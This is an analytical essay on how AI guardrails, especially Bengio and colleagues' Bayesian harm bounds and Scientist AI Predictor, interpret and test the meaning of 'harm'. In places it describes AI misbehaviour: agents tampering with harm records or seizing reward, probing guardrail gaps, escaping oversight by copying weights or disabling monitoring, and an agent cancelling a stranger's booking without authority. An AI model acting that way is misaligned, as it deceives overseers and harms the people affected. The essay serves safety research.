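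When an audience member at Bengio's talk asked which part of the plan might be hardest, Bengio said that the meanings of the latent variables might drift. He has arguments against this but can't completely rule it out. He suggested testing whether the model's meanings match those of an ordinary language model. This test could detect a bizarre meaning of "harm", but an ordinary language model also learns from what people write. If both models took "harm" to mean "what people call harm", their meanings would match and the test would miss the problem.

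Designers could check for this mistake by asking the model how probable it is that the additive will harm customers and that nobody will ever call its effects harmful. If "harm" means "what people call harm", the two halves of the question contradict each other, and the answer should be close to zero for every action. If "harm" means injury, the answer for the kidney additive should be close to 30%. A low answer for one additive would prove little, since the model might have no evidence of danger. The designers would therefore need to include known injuries that went unrecognised for a long time, and ask only about the years before they were recognised.

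A model that understood "harm" as "what a fully informed person would call harmful" would also pass, though for most bodily injuries that meaning would work almost as well for the guardrail. A human simulator is harder to catch this way because people know that some injuries go unnoticed. It could give a sensible-looking estimate for additives in general and still miss the one that its predictor has identified as dangerous.

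## The Bayesian harm bound: harm as an uncertain variable

Designers who can't tell which meaning of "harm" a model has learned could have the guardrail consider several meanings and act on the most alarming one. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., final version 2025) works out when such a rule comes with a guarantee. The oracle is a hypothetical system that can calculate exact Bayesian probabilities. The paper mostly covers how a guardrail should use those probabilities, and it leaves largely open how to build the oracle.

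### How harm enters the calculation

Bengio and colleagues set H to 1 if harm occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Their method works with any definition that sorts outcomes into harmful and not harmful.

The system considers a set of theories. Each theory τ is a hypothesis about how the world works that assigns a probability to every observation and to harm. Each theory starts with a prior weight. As data D arrive, Bayes' rule multiplies that weight by the probability the theory assigned to the data, then rescales all the weights so they add up to 1. Each theory's new weight is its posterior probability, P(τ | D).

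In the simplest case, a theory predicts which state of the world, s′, will follow if the agent takes action a in state s. A separate function, P_harm, gives the probability that a state counts as harmful. The probability of harm under the theory is then

P(H = 1 | s, a, τ) = Σ P_τ(s′ | s, a) × P_harm(H = 1 | s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states. Suppose a theory gives a 30% chance that the water utility's cheaper treatment will put lead in the water, and that P_harm is 0.9 for water with lead and 0 for clean water. The probability of harm is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27.

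Designers can fix P_harm in advance as a written definition. Harm can also be something the system observes, so that records of past harm change the weights of the theories. A language model could also supply P_harm from its knowledge of the world and of human preferences, though Bengio and colleagues say it might do so unreliably. The bounds apply in all these cases, so they give no reason to prefer either a written definition or deference to the model's own concept.

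In 2024, Bengio and colleagues left defining the safety specification to future work. The 2025 version of their paper says developers need not write one down, as long as some process generates data containing information about harm. It leaves building that process to future work.

A theory can include an interpretation of "harm" as well as a view of chemistry or medicine. Two theories might agree about what an additive does to the kidneys but disagree about whether a slight loss of function is a harm. The posterior then spreads its weight over both. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio advises against asking people to label examples of harm, because a model could too easily overfit them. He would instead have the AI consider every interpretation that is plausible given all of human culture, perhaps after people clarify in ordinary language which kinds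 of harm they care about.

On this approach, a written definition of harm is evidence about what its writers meant. It would make some interpretations much less plausible but still leave more than one. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) had already treated the goals that designers write for AI agents this way. Its agent infers what the designers probably wanted from the goal they wrote and the situations they had in mind, then plans cautiously where the possible meanings differ.

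### From the average to the most cautious plausible theory

Bengio and colleagues explain their approach with a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates of harm, the majority can outweigh the correct member, whereas the highest estimate can't be lower than the correct member's. But taking the highest estimate lets a single alarmist veto anything, so the paper's rules also account for how plausible each theory is.

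The rule in Proposition 3.3 is for data that consist of independent draws from an unchanging distribution. Write x for the proposed action and its context. The guardrail finds the theory with the highest value of

P(τ | D) × P(H = 1 | x, τ, D)

and uses that theory's estimate of harm. Once there are enough data, this estimate is at least as high as the true theory's. The reason is that the true theory eventually has the largest posterior weight. If another theory still has a larger product, its estimate of harm must be higher. The proposition doesn't give the amount of data needed.

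A guardrail's data are rarely independent, because the agent's actions affect what it observes next. Proposition 4.5 drops that assumption. The guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps the nth theory if

P(τₙ | D) ≥ α × [P(τ₁ | D) + … + P(τₙ | D)]

where α is a cut-off between 0 and 1. In words, a theory stays if it has at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The guardrail then uses the highest estimate of harm among the theories it has kept.

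Let P(τ*) be the prior weight of the true theory, and let δ be the chance of failure that the designers will accept. If α is less than δ × P(τ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail's estimate is never below the true theory's. The proof uses the fact that a true theory can lose weight through bad luck but rarely loses much. For example, the chance that its posterior ever falls below a twentieth of its prior is at most one in twenty. A small enough α therefore nearly always keeps the true theory in the set, and the guardrail's estimate, which is the highest in the set, is then at least as high as the true theory's.

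This guarantee covers every action at every time simultaneously. An agent gains nothing by trying a thousand variants of a harmful plan, whereas it would eventually get past a guardrail that makes independent errors. This is in principle the strongest protection against this kind of search considered so far, but it requires exact probabilities.

The true theory must also have a positive prior weight, since Bayes' rule can't raise a weight of zero. In the paper's example, the system in effect watches tosses of a fair coin but considers only two theories, one that the coin favours heads and one that it favours tails to the same degree. The posterior keeps swinging from near-certainty in one wrong theory to near-certainty in the other. If every theory the system considers has the wrong meaning of "harm", neither more data nor a more cautious rule will supply the right one.

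Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, devised an earlier version of this approach for an agent that acts by itself. Their agent takes the most probable models of the world until they cover a set share of the posterior, such as 95%, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across those models. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an event of a given kind, even if its designers can't specify the event precisely. The designers therefore don't need to define harm, but the guarantee applies to unprecedented events, whether or not they are harmful. It covers the first use of a harmless additive but not another case of lead poisoning.

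Using the highest estimate can also block something harmless when the theories differ over the meaning of "harm". Suppose the utility's model gives 95% of its weight to the meaning based on injury and 5% to the meaning based on what people say. The harmless additive that the public fears has estimates of 0.1% and 40%, so the average is 2.1% and a guardrail with C at 5% allows it. A guardrail that uses the highest estimate blocks it if α is 0.05 or less. With the weights reversed, the average for the kidney-damaging additive is about 2.5%, so it would also pass, but the highest estimate of 30% correctly blocks it. Unless the designers know which meaning is right, they can't block the harmful additive this way without risking blocking the harmless one.

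### Harm that occurred and harm that was recorded

Bengio and colleagues describe two theories that no amount of ordinary data can distinguish. H equals 1 under τ* when harm has occurred, and under τ† when the recording process registers harm. The theories make the same predictions about everything else.

As long as the recording process works, every harm produces a record and every record corresponds to a harm. Both theories then give the same probability to each observation, so Bayes' rule multiplies their weights by the same factor and

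P(τ* | D) / P(τ† | D) = P(τ*) / P(τ†)

however much data the system collects. Evidence can eliminate other theories, but it can't favour τ* over τ†, even if nobody ever makes a mistake in recording harm. The ratio depends entirely on the prior.

The prior may favour the wrong theory. Bengio suggests a prior that halves a theory's weight for each extra bit in its description. An injury may be harder to describe than an entry with a certain code in a hospital register. If the description of "harm occurred" is two bits longer than that of "harm was recorded", it starts with a quarter of the weight.

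Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, found the same ambiguity in agents that learn their goals from rewards. If people send a large reward to show that they like something about the world, the agent might conclude that they like the sending of the reward itself. No observation can refute this conclusion, and it gives the agent a reason to take control of the reward. The agent whose proposals a guardrail checks may well benefit from a corrupted record, even though the guardrail itself isn't trying to earn a reward.

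The two theories' predictions differ when recording fails. Suppose a customer falls ill and the register shows nothing. τ† predicted this and τ* predicted a record, so τ* loses weight although it is right about the customer. If τ* makes the missing record 100 times less probable than τ† does, a posterior of 0.2 for τ* and 0.8 for τ† becomes about 0.0025 and 0.9975. Proposition 4.5 does not prevent this because it protects whichever theory generates the data. The data come from the recording process, so after the failure that theory is τ†.

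Bengio and colleagues therefore aim to prevent the first failure. With a small enough α, both theories will very probably stay in the set as long as recording works. If τ* counts tampering as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt and every later one, which keeps the two theories from diverging.

In an invented example, the utility's agent proposes a cheap treatment that will probably poison some customers, along with new software that will keep the poisonings out of the register. The posterior weight is 0.2 for the theory "harm occurred", under which the estimated harm is 0.9, and 0.8 for the theory "harm was recorded", under which it is 0.01. C is 0.2.

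| Rule | Estimated harm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two theories | 0.188 | Allowed |
| Proposition 3.3 | 0.9 | Blocked |
| Proposition 4.5 with α = 0.1 | 0.9 | Blocked |
| Proposition 4.5 with α = 0.3 | 0.01 | Allowed |

The average passes because the wrong theory has four times the weight of the right one. Proposition 3.3's rule compares 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 with 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 and uses the first theory's estimate because the first product is larger. The verdict is right but not guaranteed, because the rule's proof assumes that data will eventually single out the true theory. Under Proposition 4.5, "harm occurred" has 0.2 of the combined weight, so it stays in the set when α is 0.1 but not when α is 0.3.

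Even when α is 0.1, getting the right verdict depends partly on luck. If the prior weight of the true theory is also 0.2, the condition α < δ × 0.2 requires δ to be above 0.5, so the guarantee holds with a probability below 50%. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and α must be below 0.01. If the description of "harm occurred" were ten bits longer than the competing description, its prior would be about one in a thousand, and the same confidence would require α to be below about 0.00005.

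A lower α also admits theories unrelated to this problem, and any admitted theory can block an action. If the leading theory has a weight of 0.8, a cut-off of 0.01 admits up to 20 others, and a cut-off of 0.00005 admits up to 4,000.

The condition that τ* must count tampering as harmful is easy to overlook. An agent could propose the new software first and the treatment a month later. Changing the software injures nobody, so both theories might give it a low probability of harm. Once the guardrail allows the change, missing records will start to count against τ*. Designers can prevent this with a written definition that counts disabling or altering the records as a harm in itself. If they leave "harm" undefined, the guardrail depends on the model's concept already including such tampering.

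A fixed definition doesn't remove the problem entirely. Bengio and colleagues also consider a specification that identifies harm correctly except in a few circumstances that are hard to reach. An agent can try to bring about those circumstances so that harm occurs without the system detecting it.

Thoroughly examining a sample of customers again helps only partly. If the examiners found injuries missing from the register, that would be evidence against the theory that harm means an entry in the register, but not against a theory that harm means either an entry or whatever the examiners find. The missing entries would also be consistent with a theory in which harm occurs and the register sometimes misses it. The later Predictor design relies on theories of this kind, which treat harm as a latent variable.

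### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their rules on a gambling problem small enough for exact calculation. In this problem, called a "bandit" after the slot machine, the agent chooses among ten arms. Each arm has ten yes-or-no features that the agent can see, and a hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features add to the payout. There are 1,024 possible lists, and each one is a theory. The agent starts with equal weight on every theory and learns from the payouts, which also vary randomly.

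If a payout exceeds a set limit, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The limit is roughly the expected payout of the best arm, so the most profitable arms are also the most dangerous. The researchers intended this to resemble a conflict between profit and safety. Episodes last at most 25 steps and end early if the guardrail rejects all ten arms.

The researchers ran 10,000 episodes and compared the two new rules with a guardrail that averages over the posterior and a "cheating" guardrail that uses the true theory. The table gives the results for different values of the rejection threshold C.

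| Guardrail | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| True theory | Near zero at small C, many at C = 0.1 | Generally higher than with the average |
| Posterior average | None at small C, frequent at larger C | Generally lower than with the true theory |
| Proposition 4.5, α near 0 | Few, even at larger C | Low, because it rejects almost everything |
| Proposition 4.5, middling α | Similar to the average, sometimes higher | Similar to the average, sometimes lower |
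| Proposition 4.5, α near 1 | Frequent | Higher up to a point, then falls as early deaths increase |
| Proposition 3.3 | Few | Low |

The deaths under the true theory come from the threshold. An agent that takes a 10% risk at each of 25 steps has a 93% chance of dying by the end. Even a perfect estimate of harm doesn't limit the total risk if C applies to one action at a time.

The results for Proposition 4.5 are less encouraging than the theorem. With a low α, the agent survives by doing very little, and with a moderate α, the rule isn't clearly better than a simple average. The theorem guarantees nothing at those moderate values. The true theory's prior weight here is 1/1,024, so α must be below about 0.001 for any guarantee and about 0.00005 for 95% confidence.

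In another test, the agent chose arms at random for 10,000 episodes, with no rejections and no deaths, and the researchers compared the guardrail's estimates with the true harm probabilities. At larger values of α, the estimates were at or above the true probabilities much more often than the theorem requires. But for arms with a true harm probability of 0.5, a large α usually gave too low an estimate. The high success rate came from the less dangerous arms, where an underestimate would have mattered less. Anyone testing a guardrail should therefore report its errors on dangerous actions separately.

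The experiment did not test deference. It used a written definition of harm, a payout above a fixed limit, and all 1,024 theories shared that definition. They differed only in how likely each arm was to exceed the limit. The agent saw every payout exactly, so recorded harm always matched actual harm.

### From an exact oracle to an approximate one

Bengio and colleagues list excess caution as the first remaining problem. Some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still classify harmless actions as harmful, and the paper sets no limit on how much they would hamper the agent. One suggested solution is to use a mentor, as Cohen and Hutter do. The mentor is a person or a known safe policy that the agent can ask to act in its place. Cohen and Hutter prove that their agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often. This requires a mentor that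 can do the job safely. The water utility has one for its existing treatment but may not have one for a new treatment.

Another open problem is how to train a model to turn a safety specification in ordinary language into the distribution over formal interpretations that Bengio proposes. The bounds would then protect against a wrong interpretation only if that distribution includes the right one with enough weight to pass the cut-off.

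A real guardrail would also have to estimate the posterior with a neural network. Bengio separates the network's possible errors by how dangerous they are. If the network includes implausible theories, the guardrail is merely too cautious. If its probabilities are slightly off, developers can measure the error and allow for it. The serious error is missing a plausible theory, because the guardrail may then classify a harmful action as safe with high confidence. Sampling theories from the network won't reveal the omission, since the missing theory would almost never be sampled.

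Bengio's remedies are to search more widely for theories during training and to have the AI read everything people have written, so that it misses only theories that people have missed too. This would probably cover the right meaning of "harm", since people have often written about injuries that went unrecorded. It would help less with the kidney-damaging additive, because nobody has noticed that effect and the network would have to come up with the theory unaided.

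An agent may also learn to find the few actions for which the network's estimate is badly wrong, a danger that the exact bound rules out. The paper leaves open how designers could prevent this. In their later work on the Predictor, Bengio and colleagues propose widening the safety margin according to the size of the approximation error. That works only if the error is small compared with C. If C were 5%, a guardrail that added ten percentage points to every estimate would block every action.

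One of Bengio's co-authors introduced the paper on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI safety, and raised the objection that obtaining the oracle is the hard part and may require solving the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The co-author answered "yes, I think so", and expected Bengio to agree. Bengio later proposed acting only on confident answers, in an attempt to manage without a full solution. But even a full solution would not remove the ambiguity about records, because an oracle that reported its beliefs with perfect honesty would still give the utility a weight of 0.8 for the theory that harm means an entry in the register.

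## The Scientist AI Predictor: designers name the harm, the model interprets it

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Bengio and colleagues, replaces the exact oracle with a model, the Predictor, that developers could train to approximate the oracle's probabilities. Designers choose the harmful event H and describe it in ordinary language, and the Predictor interprets the description. If the wording has several plausible readings, the Predictor should give each some weight.

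H can be anything from a long written definition to the sentence "someone is harmed". The only formal requirement is that it be written in the language used to query the Predictor, which lets designers combine statements with "and", "or" and "not". The wording of H therefore determines how much of the definition designers supply and how much they leave to the model's own concept of harm.

### The release rule

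A guardrail with a fixed threshold C looks at one probability of harm. This one compares two: the probability of H if the system releases the Predictor's answer to a user, and the probability if it withholds the answer. The comparison uses log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p, written logit p, is ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at 50%, about −1.4 at 20% and about −4.6 at 1%. The guardrail calculates

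Δ = max{0, logit P(H | c, release) − logit P(H | c, withhold)}

where c is the context, which can include earlier queries. It withholds the answer if Δ is at least θ, a threshold that the designers choose.

The Predictor treats the release as an intervention, something imposed from outside. Otherwise the estimate could be misleading, because learning that a guardrail released an answer would be evidence that the answer was safe.

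With θ at 1, a release may multiply the odds of harm by at most about 2.7. If the probability of H is 1% without the release, it can be at most about 2.7% with it. The rule is strict about rare catastrophes because it stops an answer that raises the probability of a disaster from one in a million to one in a thousand, which a C of 5% would allow. But it is lenient about common harms. It allows a rise from 30% to 50%, for example, because Δ is only 0.85. Designers would probably need a different θ for each kind of harm.

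Withholding the answer is the baseline here, as the default action is in the counterfactual formula, but the two methods can disagree. In the earlier example of a disease with two treatments, both treatments make "the patient dies" less likely than no treatment does, so Δ is zero and the guardrail allows both. The rule misses the deaths of patients who would have lived without treatment 2, because the treatment saves more patients than it kills. The designers could catch those deaths by writing the comparison with no treatment into H.

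Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice. They say that cases where silence is risky need a separate analysis, and that a guardrail for an agent needs a safe default action.

Small increases can also add up. If ten answers each raise the log-odds of H by 0.9, all ten pass, but together they could raise its probability from 1% to about 99%. The paper therefore sets a second limit for the whole period of use. Designers would have to check that the guarded system stays below it, perhaps by giving the system a risk budget and deducting from it with each release.

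### An invented example: two readings of one sentence

Suppose the water utility's engineers ask the Predictor whether a cheaper treatment will cut costs by a tenth. Its answer is yes, and if the guardrail releases that answer, the utility will adopt the treatment. The designers have set θ to 1 and written H as "the water harms a customer".

The Predictor estimates the probability of H under two readings: a customer needs hospital treatment, or a customer suffers a lasting injury, whether or not anyone treats it. Both probabilities are 1% if the guardrail withholds the answer. If the guardrail releases it, the probability of hospital treatment stays at 1%, but the probability of lasting injury rises to 20% because the new process slowly leaches lead. The Predictor's overall estimate for H is the average of the two, weighted by the plausibility it assigns to each reading.

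| Weight on "lasting injury" | Probability of H after release | Δ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0 | Release |
| 0.01 | 1.19% | 0.18 | Release |
| 0.05 | 1.95% | 0.68 | Release |
| 0.3 | 6.7% | 1.96 | Withhold |
| 1 | 20% | 3.21 | Withhold |

Bengio expects an ambiguous question about harm to lead to rejection in most cases. In this example, the guardrail withholds the answer only if the dangerous reading has a weight of about 0.09 or more, so it would do so at 0.3 but not at 0.05. Averaging the estimates reduces the effect of a reading with a low weight. A guardrail that instead used the highest estimate among the plausible readings could withhold the answer even at a weight of 0.01.

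Ambiguity can also hide a danger that the Predictor has identified. Suppose "harms a customer" might mean that the water causes anyone the slightest discomfort, which is 99% likely whatever the guardrail does. If this reading has a weight of 0.2 and "lasting injury" has 0.8, releasing the answer raises the probability of H from 20.6% to 35.8%. Δ is then only 0.77, compared with 3.21 for "lasting injury" alone, so the guardrail releases the answer. The broad reading raises both probabilities to a range where the same danger changes the log-odds much less.

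Complete ignorance has a similar effect. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio says that if the Predictor's understanding didn't extend to a new subject, its probabilities would be far from 0 and 1, which he considers the right kind of humility. But if the Predictor gave H a probability of 50% both with and without the release, Δ would be zero and the rule would release the answer. The rule therefore needs a separate check on how reliable the estimates are. Bengio and colleagues do recommend abstaining when uncertainty is large, and they leave to future work an error estimate that would adjust the threshold.

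The designers could avoid much of this trouble by calculating Δ for each reading separately, or by writing H as "a customer needs hospital treatment or suffers a lasting injury". The probability of that event is at most 2% if the guardrail withholds the answer and at least 20% if the guardrail releases it, so Δ is at least 2.5 no matter how the Predictor would have weighted the two readings. Both remedies require the designers to think of the dangerous reading themselves, which is most of the work of writing a definition.

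### Why the Predictor might learn factual meanings

Designers who let the Predictor interpret the harm they name need it to give enough weight to the interpretation they intend. Bengio and colleagues say a Predictor has "semantic coverage" if it does not confidently exclude the intended interpretation unless the data logically rule it out. They set no minimum weight, so a Predictor might meet this condition and still release the answer about the cheaper treatment. They argue informally, starting from how the Predictor learns, that training will produce semantic coverage.

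Suppose the training data include a leaflet in which a company calls its paint harmless. The data pipeline records this claim as a communication act. A second model, the Explainer, proposes statements that might explain the leaflet, and the Predictor estimates how likely each one is to be true. One of these statements must be the claim itself, "the paint is harmless", written in factual syntax. Training adjusts the estimates according to how well the explanation fits the data.

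Without this requirement, the Predictor would see factual syntax mainly in proofs, program outputs and measurements. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that these verified truths are mainly meant to teach the model a way of expressing facts, which people can then use to ask about psychology or politics. He said training the Predictor requires some verified truths.

Bengio and colleagues call the next step semantic anchoring. The words "the paint is harmless" express both the hidden fact and what many people claim, so a single meaning has to fit many kinds of records. These could include children's blood tests, a report in French and a rival's warning that the paint is poisonous. If the Predictor took "harmless" to mean "profitable", it could explain the leaflet but not the blood tests. It could add exceptions to keep that meaning, but the prior favours short descriptions, so each exception would have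 to explain enough extra data to justify the added length.

The argument also assumes that facts will be central to the best explanations. Facts cause beliefs, which cause people to say things. One fact about a chemical can explain what many people in different countries say about it, whereas a theory that mentions only their statements must account for each one separately. Facts also constrain each other more than statements do. It can be true that one person said a paint was harmless and another said it was poisonous, but the paint cannot be both.

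This is a good reason to expect that the Predictor won't learn a bizarre meaning of "harm", but a weaker reason to expect that it will distinguish harm from something that nearly always accompanies it, such as an entry in a hospital register or an expert's warning. Ordinary language provides some evidence for that distinction. People write sentences such as "everyone thought asbestos was safe, but it wasn't", which would contradict itself if "safe" meant "what everyone thinks is safe". Text about past mistakes contains many corrections of this kind, and learning to make sense of them could lead the Predictor to separate harm from opinions about harm.

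### The part of "harm" that is a value judgement

Anchoring helps much more with the factual claim in "harm" than with the judgement that what happened was bad enough to matter.

Bengio and colleagues discuss the sentence "Red is the best color", which is phrased as a factual claim but expresses a preference. The pipeline would record only that a particular person said it. It can treat "torture is wrong" the same way, because everyone can agree that someone said it, including philosophers who think moral sentences express attitudes and are neither true nor false. For those who think moral claims can be true, the paper does not guarantee that the Predictor will converge on the moral truth. Its argument for accuracy covers only statements with a determinate truth value.

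H must be a statement of that kind, but "the additive harms customers" may be only partly one. If doctors disagree about whether the additive reduces kidney function, tests can settle the question, and the answer will help explain the customers' medical records. But the doctors might instead agree that each customer loses 2% of kidney function and will never feel any effect, yet disagree about whether this is a harm, which no test will settle. The Predictor can learn each doctor's standard, and those standards fully explain which doctors call the loss a harm, so adding "a 2% loss is a harm" as a further hidden fact explains nothing more.

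How the Predictor would treat such a sentence depends partly on the pipeline. If the pipeline records it as a claim, the Predictor must give it a probability that the data don't determine. The number might reflect the share of doctors who agree, or just the prior. If the pipeline records it as a preference, the Predictor gets little training in treating such sentences as facts. A guardrail that asked about undefined "harm" would then be using factual syntax where the Predictor has the least training with it.

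The Predictor is sometimes right to rely on what people say. H means what the designers meant by it, and ordinary usage is good evidence of that. If hardly anyone would call an unnoticeable 2% loss a harm, the designers probably didn't intend to include it. Usage can help settle which injuries count, but whether the additive causes them depends on what it does to kidneys. An ideal Predictor would keep these two questions separate, though the training objective doesn't specify where one ends and the other begins.

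Designers can make more of the judgement themselves by writing it into H, such as "a customer loses at least 2% of kidney function". They can also use somebody else's standard. LawZero points out that the Predictor can forecast whether an action is likely to violate a moral principle without caring about the principle. The utility could therefore ask whether a court would find that the utility had breached its duty of care to customers. That question has a determinate answer, but the guardrail would then miss any harm the court fails to recognise.

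### What depends on choosing H well

Bengio and colleagues don't claim to know how designers should choose H. They concede that an H that could withstand optimisation would, on its own, arguably solve the alignment problem. But they argue that H need not be perfect, because it affects only the guardrail and the analysis of its safety.

This reply is right about the Predictor's training. The Predictor learns to match the posterior on every question, and nothing rewards it for making H more or less likely. A badly written H therefore can't give it a bad goal, whereas a badly written reward can give an agent one. Designers can also revise H later without changing what the Predictor is trying to learn, much as users of gpt-oss-safeguard can edit a policy. However, the paper requires a minimum share of the training queries to concern the guardrail's questions about H, so the Predictor may be less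 accurate if designers switch to an H that training barely covered.

The reply is less reassuring about the guardrail, which protects the utility's customers. If H leaves out an injury, the guardrail doesn't check for it, and the paper's main safety theorem doesn't cover it. The theorem limits the chance that training produces a "dangerous" Predictor, defined as one whose guarded answers would raise the log-odds of H too far over the whole period of use. If H is "a customer needs hospital treatment within 30 days", a Predictor whose answers led the utility to adopt a series of slow-acting poisons might not count as dangerous.

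The theorem also measures danger by the posterior's estimate of H, so a Predictor that matched a posterior with the wrong meaning of "harm" could count as safe. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it is a separate question whether the posterior recognises the relevant hazards.

The theorem gives a low probability only if dangerous Predictors are rare to begin with. The paper argues that they are rare because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In its example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot must wrongly approve 100 turns of conversation with each of 100 users for serious harm to occur. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10^−20,000. This figure is only an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence.

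Errors about meaning are clearly not independent, because a single wrong reading of "severe harm" could cause all 10,000 mistakes. Bengio and colleagues reply that a shift in meaning is dangerous only if it systematically lets H through, that such a shift would conflict with paraphrases and contradictions elsewhere in the data, and that nothing in training favors it. This is persuasive for a strange meaning that arises by accident, but less so for a blind spot that most writers share, since the data would then support the wrong reading.

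An agent supervised by the guardrail might search for gaps in H, even though the Predictor doesn't, and the concession about optimisation would then apply in full. The paper doesn't cover adversarial queries or the safety of agents built on the Predictor.

Bengio also hopes to build an agent out of the Predictor. He told 80,000 Hours that the system could estimate the probability that an action will achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and choose actions accordingly. H, or something like it, would then be part of what the agent optimises. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, a LessWrong post, argues that the programme as a whole would run into the same kinds of alignment failure as agentic AI. This objection is stronger against the planned agent than against a Predictor that only answers questions, because the Predictor has no goal for a flawed H to distort.

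### How the paper's own examples define harm

Most of Bengio and colleagues' examples of H are written definitions. They define escape from human oversight as actions that meaningfully reduce people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut down the system, such as copying the model's parameters to an outside server or persuading operators to turn off monitoring. Another example is the concentration of economic, computing or political resources by one actor "beyond a specified threshold". In the chatbot example, H is severe harm to the mental health of N initially healthy users.

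These definitions are much more operational than the general question that Fornasiere and colleagues suggest for a guardrail, "Will taking this action cause harm to humans?" An investigator would not need a theory of harm to find out whether a copy of the parameters had reached an outside server. The Predictor still has to decide what counts as "meaningfully" reducing oversight, or when distress becomes "severe". The chatbot example leaves the most to interpretation, because psychologists disagree about where ordinary distress ends and harm begins.

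Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, divide the question differently, by specific outcome. In their example, an agent proposes to install a software patch, and the Predictor separately estimates the chances that the patch will repair the flaw, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. The designers set thresholds for these outcomes in advance. Estimating each outcome separately prevents a broad reading of "harm" from hiding a specific danger, and lets engineers check each forecast afterwards. However, no question covers a kind of damage that is not on the list. A designer could keep a general question about harm as an extra check, with its own threshold. The answer could block an action but could not clear one that a specific question had flagged.

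### Testing what the Predictor means

The paper does not test its assumptions about meaning. Bengio and colleagues describe them as premises that developers should test in any actual system, and LawZero likewise says they would benefit from empirical stress-testing. The paper specifies the requirements the data pipeline must meet but does not give a finished algorithm.

Experiments on existing language models are only partial evidence about the Predictor, because it would not start from one. Bengio and colleagues argue that it should learn at least as much about language as those models do, since a good enough Predictor would contain the information needed to predict the next word of a text. They have not verified that current training methods would achieve this. If they are right, the Predictor would probably learn some internal distinction between harmful and harmless, as ordinary models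 do even without safety training. But ordinary models have no separate factual syntax, so the experiments cannot show whether "harm" in a factual query would take its meaning from that distinction.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero's plans include two kinds of experiment. In one, researchers would train models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. In the other, they would continue training an existing model with the new objective, which is cheaper but loses the mathematical guarantees. Both are meant to show that honesty improves without a loss of ability. A model could pass both while using the wrong concept of harm, so that concept would need separate tests.

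The paper suggests comparing factual statements with reports of what people said, checking that paraphrases and translations get similar probabilities, and looking for contradictions. For the utility, testers could compare "the additive harms customers" with "the health agency says the additive harms customers". If the two probabilities always rose and fell together, the model would probably be treating the factual statement as a report of what the agency says.

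However, a Predictor that took "harms" to mean "does what most people consider harmful" could pass nearly all of these tests. That meaning stays the same under translation and paraphrase, produces no contradictions, and differs from the opinion of one agency. Testers would have to include the statement "most people consider the additive's effects harmful" in the comparison, and choose cases where what most people consider harmful differs from what actually injures people.

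Bengio proposes checking for drifting meanings by comparing the Predictor with an ordinary language model, which works better for some questions than for others. Suppose testers give both models all the facts about a customer who loses a tenth of her kidney function and never finds out, then ask whether she was harmed. The ordinary model's answer is evidence of how people use the word "harmed", so a large difference between the answers would be a warning that the word has a different meaning in the Predictor's answers.

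If the testers ask instead whether a particular additive harms customers, the answer also depends on each model's estimate of the additive's effects. A good Predictor should sometimes disagree with an ordinary model because it evaluates the evidence better. If developers treated every such disagreement as drift and retrained the Predictor to remove it, they would train it to repeat common opinion. Even when the facts are stated, a single ordinary model would be an unreliable standard, since different models often interpret the same rule differently. Testers could use several models and exclude the cases on which they disagree.

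### Who should name the harms

Bengio and colleagues say that people should choose H because the choice is normative. In describing the guardrail, LawZero gives the job to the system's designers. Bengio said in his talk that society should define right and wrong, preferably democratically, and that people should decide on the red lines. Lu and Bengio leave it to "humans" to define unacceptable harms, risk thresholds and the decisions that need a person's approval. None of these proposals explains how a public decision would become the wording of H. They also need a way to handle disagreement, since Fornasiere and colleagues describe human values as hard to specify, open to revision and far from universally shared.

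A written H makes public choice easier because a legislature or regulator can debate its wording, though the weights that the Predictor gives to different readings are harder to debate. If a city council chose the words "harms a customer", the weight on the reading "lasting injury" would determine whether the utility's engineers got their answer, and nobody would have voted on that weight. The utility could publish H with the Predictor's verdicts on a set of worked cases, so that council members who disliked a verdict could change the wording before the guardrail came into use.

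Whoever chooses H must also decide how small a harm to include. Lu and Bengio recount a case that ABC News reported in Australia. A man asked his personal AI agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and it removed the first person on the list. The man moved up to third and asked the agent to undo the change, but it could not restore the reservation.

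An H about escaping oversight or concentrating power would not cover this cancellation. "Someone is made worse off" would, but it would also cover every honest booking that took the last place in a class. A rule about permissions would have worked better than either, because the agent had no authority to cancel a stranger's reservation, whether or not the loss counted as harm. Lu and Bengio want such controls to operate alongside the Predictor, and they want a person to review doubtful actions. With those controls in place, designers can reserve H for harm that an agent could cause within its permissions, for example if the water utility's agent proposed a treatment that leached lead.
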